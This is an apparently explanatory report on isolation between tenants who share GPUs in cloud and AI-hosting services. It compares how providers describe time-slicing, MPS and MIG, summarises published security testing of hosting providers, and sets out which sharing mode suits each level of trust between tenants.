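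Even a strictly enforced memory limit doesn't close side channels, because tenants still share the PCIe link and, except under MIG, the L2 cache.

### Which limits reach customers

The table compares what the providers tell customers about modes other than MIG. "Unclear" means the wording could refer to separate address spaces or only to the amount of memory.

| Guide | Date | Address-space | Capacity | Fault | Performance | Tenants who distrust each other |
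|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, time-slicing | Undated, covers Kubernetes 1.36 | not mentioned | denied | not mentioned | denied | not mentioned |
| Google Cloud, time-sharing | Undated | claimed | denied | claimed | claimed | told not to share |
| Google Cloud, MPS | Undated | unclear | capped by default | limited | limited | not mentioned |
| Microsoft, time-slicing | Undated | unclear | denied | not mentioned | denied | not mentioned |
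| Microsoft, MPS | Undated | unclear | denied | not mentioned | denied | not mentioned |
| Red Hat, time-slicing | 2026 | unclear | denied | denied by implication | denied | not mentioned |
| NVIDIA, Run:ai | Undated, version 2.25 | claimed | claimed | not mentioned | optional | not mentioned |
| Vultr, plans under 10 GB | Undated, older | not mentioned | claimed | not mentioned | claimed | denies that customers share |
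| Alibaba Cloud, cGPU | Undated | not mentioned | claimed | implied by a broad claim | claimed | suggests multi-tenant rendering |
| Tencent Cloud, qGPU | June 27, 2024 | not mentioned | claimed | not mentioned | claimed | not mentioned |

Every provider that offers plain time-slicing repeats NVIDIA's warning about memory capacity, probably because customers who run out of memory complain. Most providers omit its warning about faults, even though NVIDIA puts both warnings in the same sentence, and Google's claim of error isolation contradicts it on a plain reading. Amazon and Microsoft repeat the limits on speed, but Google softens them and Vultr, in an older answer, states the opposite.

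Providers repeat NVIDIA's promises about MIG but omit the list of parts that shows the limits of those promises. Microsoft describes "strong workload isolation" and Google Cloud describes "hardware isolation", but neither mentions the PCIe link that all instances share. Google also recommends running several containers in each instance to use the GPU more fully. In its example, seven instances run three containers each, for a total of 21, and containers in the same instance have only the separation that time-sharing provides. AWS, by contrast, tells customers that time-slicing has no effect on a MIG instance and that they should use MPS there instead.

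NVIDIA's guides to these modes contain no warning about side channels, so the providers can't be blamed for leaving one out. None of the providers' guides to time-slicing includes the advice for privacy-sensitive users that NVIDIA gave Kim and colleagues. Google's instruction to share only within a trust boundary would still protect customers, as NVIDIA's old advice on MPS once did.

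## Do operators keep customers who do not trust each other within these limits?

Some operators don't keep customers who distrust each other within these limits, but no one has published data on how many. Cloud companies typically don't disclose how many customers use each type of machine, and the available surveys of GPU sharing don't report whether the people sharing a GPU trust each other. The best evidence comes from researchers who tested machines at real providers. They found clouds that run several virtual machines on one GPU under a scheduler that exposes more than it needs to, and AI hosting companies that separate customers so poorly that an attacker wouldn't need a side channel.

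### Measurements on rented machines

Jin and colleagues used VMs with shared GPUs on Microsoft Azure and Vultr to time the turns that other VMs took on the same GPU. The length of these turns varied on both clouds. Turn lengths vary under the default vGPU scheduler but not under the strict ones, so the researchers concluded that Azure and Vultr use the default. The reasoning is sound, but it is based on about 100 turns from each cloud, and either company may have changed its settings since.

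The measurement also indicates that other VMs were using those GPUs at the time. Jin and colleagues don't say whose VMs they were. On a public cloud they probably belonged to other customers, which would make this the most direct evidence that strangers share GPUs.

Both companies stayed within NVIDIA's advice, since NVIDIA has marked time-sliced vGPU as suitable for multiple tenants. But the default scheduler exposes how long each turn on the GPU lasts, which a strict scheduler would probably hide. Providers have a commercial reason to keep the default, because it wastes less GPU time.

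To show that shared GPUs have become common, Jin and colleagues counted the regions where Azure offers its A10 series. The number rose from five in 2022 (three in the United States and two in Europe) to 48 in 2025. They argue that a cloud company expands only where it sees lasting demand. The increase is good evidence of growth but poor evidence of scale, because a region could have ten of these machines or ten thousand. It also doesn't show how often two customers are on the same GPU.

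### Surveys of companies

Most published figures are about companies that share GPUs among their own teams or programs. In ClearML's 2024 survey, *Unveiling Future Landscapes, Key Insights, and Business Benchmarks*, 39% of respondents used multi-instance GPUs to manage GPU use. The survey covered 1,000 companies in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, according to Westfair Online.

Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, measured clusters directly and got a very different result. It found GPU sharing "nearly absent in practice", though it gives no percentage. It examined tens of thousands of Kubernetes clusters on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, with GPU data up to April 2026.

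Both results could be right. A company with one partitioned server counts as a MIG user in ClearML's survey but hardly affects a measurement of whole clusters. Cast AI's sample may also understate sharing, because it covers companies that had not yet turned on Cast AI's cost-cutting features, and companies that already share GPUs have less need for those features. For public clouds, direct measurement is still better evidence than managers' own reports.

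Neither company reports who shares with whom, and the known examples involve people who work together. Cast AI describes ALLEN Digital, an online education company that put seven AI models on time-sliced GPUs, which cut its costs by 20% at first. In *Expected behavior with NVIDIA GPU Operator and time-slicing*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, an administrator describes presenting four A40 GPUs as 40 replicas for several teams. The administrator chose time-slicing because the teams' programs would often be idle and the A40 doesn't support MIG, and later asked how to keep production work on one GPU and prototypes on another. Side channels may not matter to these teams because they are colleagues, but a prototype that used up a GPU's memory could still stop production work.

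Malmborg's *AI Infrastructure Isn't Limited By GPUs. It's Limited By Multi-Tenancy* reports on a 2025 survey in which 34.3% of respondents named sharing GPUs across teams as a challenge. About half (51%) preferred to train and run models in one cluster but on separate machines, so the two kinds of work never share a GPU. The article gives no sample size and promotes vCluster's software for dividing clusters.

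Companies seem to worry more about other security risks than about side channels. In a ClearML (2025) survey of large enterprises, 58% worried about software that automatically copies sensitive credentials, such as passwords, to the machines that run jobs, and 38% named users who share credentials as a major weakness. ClearML's summary doesn't mention side channels, but this is weak evidence that companies worry less about them, since respondents may not have had that option.

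### What testers found at AI hosting companies

The research company SemiAnalysis rates "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI. For the second edition of its ratings, ClusterMAX 2.0, it reviewed 84 providers and interviewed more than 140 of their customers. For the third, it examined 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes serious failures to keep customers apart.

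One provider used vCluster in a mode where customers share machines, despite clear instructions in vCluster's documentation to give each customer separate ones. The provider's software was also more than two years out of date. The testers used two accounts of their own to show that one customer could run code in another's environment. A company that sold the public access to language models used the same infrastructure, so its users' prompts were also at risk. The provider eventually fixed the problem, mainly by updating vCluster and following its recommendations. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) confirms that the setup went against its advice.

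Other providers had not installed NVIDIA's published fix for CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in its software for running containers on GPUs. The testers used the flaw to escape from containers at several providers and take full control of the VM underneath. The VM still limited the damage, because they would have had to break out of it too to reach the physical machine. Even when NVIDIA accepts a flaw as a bug and fixes it, customers are protected only after the operator installs the patch.

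At another provider, the testers found that the access key behind their monitoring dashboard could read every customer's data, including how busy each customer's GPUs were, what their programs were called, and how many requests their language models received. An attacker with that key would have had little reason to spend weeks building a side channel.

These failures were in networks, containers and management software, not in the GPU sharing modes, and many could have harmed a customer who had a whole GPU. Nanos and colleagues don't report how many of the 25 providers failed each test, so readers can't work out a failure rate. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in its ratings, but its testers told the providers how to reproduce each finding, which makes the individual cases credible.

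The most careful customers avoid sharing GPUs. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI labs rent bare metal clusters (whole physical machines) and generally give the provider's staff read-only access. These labs need thousands of GPUs at a time, so they lose little by refusing to share one. There appears to be no independent count of hosting companies that promise never to share a GPU between customers, and such a promise would be hard for a customer to check.

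### A default that makes a shared GPU look like a whole one

In Kubernetes, a tenant may not notice that a GPU is shared, and many AI services run on Kubernetes. *Kubernetes Fuels AI Growth; Organizational Culture Remains the Decisive Factor* (Aniszczyk, 2026) reports that 66% of organizations that have adopted AI use Kubernetes to scale inference (running trained models).

A Pod normally requests a GPU under the name `nvidia.com/gpu`. NVIDIA provides a setting, `renameByDefault`, that determines whether time-sliced GPUs get a different name. Despite what the setting's name suggests, it is off by default. On a machine with T4 GPUs, it has these effects:

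| | `renameByDefault: false` (the default) | `renameByDefault: true` |
|---|---|---|
| Name that a Pod requests | `nvidia.com/gpu` | `nvidia.com/gpu.shared` |
| Product label on the machine | `Tesla-T4-SHARED` | `Tesla-T4` |
| Result of an ordinary request for `nvidia.com/gpu` | The Pod may get a time-sliced GPU | The machine offers none, so the Pod has to go elsewhere or wait |

With the default, a configuration file written for a whole GPU also works on a shared one. Teams can therefore start sharing without rewriting their files, which may be why NVIDIA chose this default. But a tenant can also end up sharing a GPU without having agreed to it, so turning the setting on is safer.

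Tenants who write their own configurations can avoid time-sliced machines by requesting `nvidia.com/gpu` and requiring the exact product label `Tesla-T4`. The label excludes those machines under the default setting, and the request excludes them under the other setting. This works only if the operator uses NVIDIA's standard labels, and it doesn't help customers of a service that writes the configuration for them.

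### Two tenants on one T4

Suppose an operator presents one T4, with 16 GB of memory, as four replicas, and tenants A and B each request one. Nothing reserves a quarter of the GPU for either tenant, and two more Pods could join at any time.

If A and B each run one busy process, each gets half the computing time. If B starts two more, B has three of the four processes and A's share falls to a quarter. Memory goes to whoever asks first. If B takes 12 gigabytes, A can no longer load a 6-gigabyte model, even though both requested the same thing.

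B can't read A's data directly but may be able to crash A's program. In an article on combining underused GPU workloads, NVIDIA warns that time-slicing and MPS provide limited isolation in production, and that a fatal error in one process can lead to a GPU reset that affects others.

B could probably also time A's turns to recognize a well-known neural network that A is training. Kim and colleagues' attack worked on an RTX 2080 Ti, which belongs to the same generation as the T4, but they didn't test a T4. A can do all of this to B as well.

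### The same tenants inside a MIG instance

Now suppose the operator moves A and B to a 40-gigabyte A100 and divides it into seven MIG instances of 5 gigabytes each. An operator can also time-slice each instance. One of NVIDIA's sample configurations presents every 5-gigabyte instance as two replicas, so the GPU has room for 14 Pods instead of seven. If A and B share an instance, MIG protects them from the tenants in the other six but not from each other.

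| Can B do this to A? | One T4, time-sliced | Same MIG instance, time-sliced | Separate MIG instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read A's data through ordinary memory accesses | No | No | No |
| Use up memory that A needs | Yes, from a pool of 16 GB | Yes, from a pool of 5 GB | No |
| Take computing time from A by starting more processes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stop A's program with a fatal error | Possibly | Possibly | No, according to NVIDIA |
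| Time A's turns | Probably | Probably, but untested | No, because they don't take turns |
| Learn about A from other shared parts | Probably | Probably | Yes, through the last-level TLB and the PCIe link |

A is in some ways worse off than on the T4, because A and B share a much smaller pool of memory, which B can use up. Yet A may believe it is safer, since the machine's product label now includes "MIG". With the default naming, the label can be `A100-SXM4-40GB-MIG-1g.5gb-SHARED`, where only "SHARED" shows that the instance has more than one tenant.

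The same sample configuration also presents an instance that takes up the whole A100 as seven replicas. Seven tenants could share that instance or have one small instance each, and in both cases the operator could truthfully tell them that they are using MIG. Only giving them separate instances separates them in hardware. A customer should therefore ask whether anyone else uses its instance, not just whether the provider uses MIG.

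### When customers misread a limit

Customers sometimes depend on a protection that the vendor has explicitly ruled out. In 2025, researchers defeated confidential computing protections on Intel and AMD servers by attaching inexpensive devices to the memory. Both companies had already declared such physical attacks out of scope, but some blockchain networks relied on this hardware to keep secrets on machines run by independent operators, who could open the machines whenever they liked. A few networks don't show how common this mistake is, and a physical attack is very different from a GPU side channel.

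Operators can make a similar mistake with NVIDIA's BlueField cards, small computers that handle a server's networking and often enforce the separation between customers. Nanos and colleagues explain that a BlueField card trusts its server's administrator by default. That is reasonable in a company's own data center, but a provider that rents out whole servers often makes the customer the administrator, so the card trusts the customer it is supposed to contain. NVIDIA offers a stricter "zero-trust" mode for this situation. The testers checked only a handful of providers and found at least one server where the customer's side still had a path to the card.

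This also affects customers who rent a whole machine. Erasing a server's disks doesn't erase its BlueField card, so one customer's changes to the card could still be there when the next customer arrives. Providers also need to reinstall the card's software between customers.

### Matching the mode to the level of trust

Cloud companies discuss trust more openly in their general Kubernetes advice than in most of their GPU guides. Alibaba Cloud considers light separation sufficient when all tenants belong to one organization, but recommends a separate cluster for each external customer. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* describes the cluster as the only Kubernetes construct that provides a strong security boundary. Google Cloud suggests operators might keep untrusted outside code off machines that process sensitive information.

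Separate clusters can still share a physical GPU, because their machines may be VMs that take turns on it through vGPU. An operator therefore has to choose the GPU mode separately from the cluster setup.

The table shows what the evidence implies for six levels of trust, assuming that the operator installs security updates promptly and that each MIG instance has only one tenant. The boundary between the third and fourth rows is a matter of judgment, because researchers have measured most of these leaks in laboratories and nobody has reported a real attack.

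| Trust between tenants | Suitable mode | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of one application | MPS or time-slicing | One part crashes another or uses up its memory |
| Colleagues with no secrets from each other | Time-slicing with enforced memory limits, or MIG for work that must not fail | Crashes and slowdowns under time-slicing |
| Teams in one organization that keep some secrets from each other | A separate MIG instance for each team | A neighbor may recognize a well-known model or measure the length of its answers |
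| Strangers whose activity is not sensitive | MIG-backed vGPU, or time-sliced vGPU if the provider tells customers that they share | A neighbor may infer which program or website a customer is using |
| Strangers with confidential work | A whole GPU for each customer, passed through to its own VM | A flaw in the VM software, or leaks through other parts of the machine |
| Customers who expect a determined attacker | A whole machine for each customer, with its firmware and network cards reset between customers | The provider's network, storage and staff access |
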